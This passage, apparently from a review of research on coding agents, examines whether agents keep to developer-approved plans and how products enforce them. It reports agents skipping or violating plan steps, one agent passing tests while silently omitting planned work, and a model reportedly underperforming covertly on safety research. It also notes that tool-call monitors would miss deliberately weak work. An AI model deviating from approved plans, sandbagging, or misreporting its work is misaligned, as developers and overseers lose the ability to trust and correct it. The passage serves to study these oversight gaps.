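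Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who use coding agents, most of them at large software companies. Six described skimming, rushing or passing through plan review, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. They often expected to check the code afterwards or be able to undo the change.

### Whether products enforce the plans they show

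Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a plan mode, in which the agent explores the code, drafts a plan and waits for the developer to accept it. Felder and colleagues describe such a plan as a detailed instruction prompt. The agent receives it as text to follow, much like the advisory plans given to SWE-agent. The agent writes the plan after reading files and running commands, so untrusted content in a project could influence it before anyone reviews it.

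Felder and colleagues tested whether agents keep to accepted plans by having 16 developers review plans in Claude Code or Codex. Each developer used the product's own plan mode for one task and Waypoint, a more structured review tool, for another. The agents then implemented the plans without supervision. The researchers traced 51 specific requests that the developers had added to the plans. Agents followed 11 of the 18 requests made in the products' own plan modes. In one case, the agent skipped the last step of the accepted plan, a check of every requirement.

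With Waypoint, the agents followed 31 of 33 requests. The two sets of requests differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Waypoint does not enforce plans either, and one agent used a method that the accepted plan had explicitly ruled out. Developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes on review and revision with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. With Waypoint, they were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did not score significantly better on a test of their understanding of the plan and the code.

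These products do enforce other restrictions. Yan reports that Claude Code uses software to apply rules about tools, commands and file paths, and that Codex combines fixed policies with an operating-system sandbox. These rules apply whether or not an action is in the accepted plan. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans agent-written code and pauses execution until someone approves any sensitive tool calls. This makes the approval binding, but only for those calls. ACE goes further by checking the whole plan against fixed policies and then running only that plan.

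### Poor work within an approved plan

Even an agent bound to a plan can do the steps badly. In 38% of CapLite's failed runs without attacks, no check stopped the agent, but it gave a wrong answer or did the task incorrectly. Tests of the outcome can also miss skipped work. In the study by Felder and colleagues, one agent passed every test of the requested behaviour although it had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

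A model might also do poor work for reasons its user cannot see. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. We can only infer how this applies to enforced plans, but a monitor that checks only tool calls would probably miss such behaviour. If a plan tells an agent to read some data, analyse it and save a report, a careful analysis and a deliberately weak one can produce the same calls.
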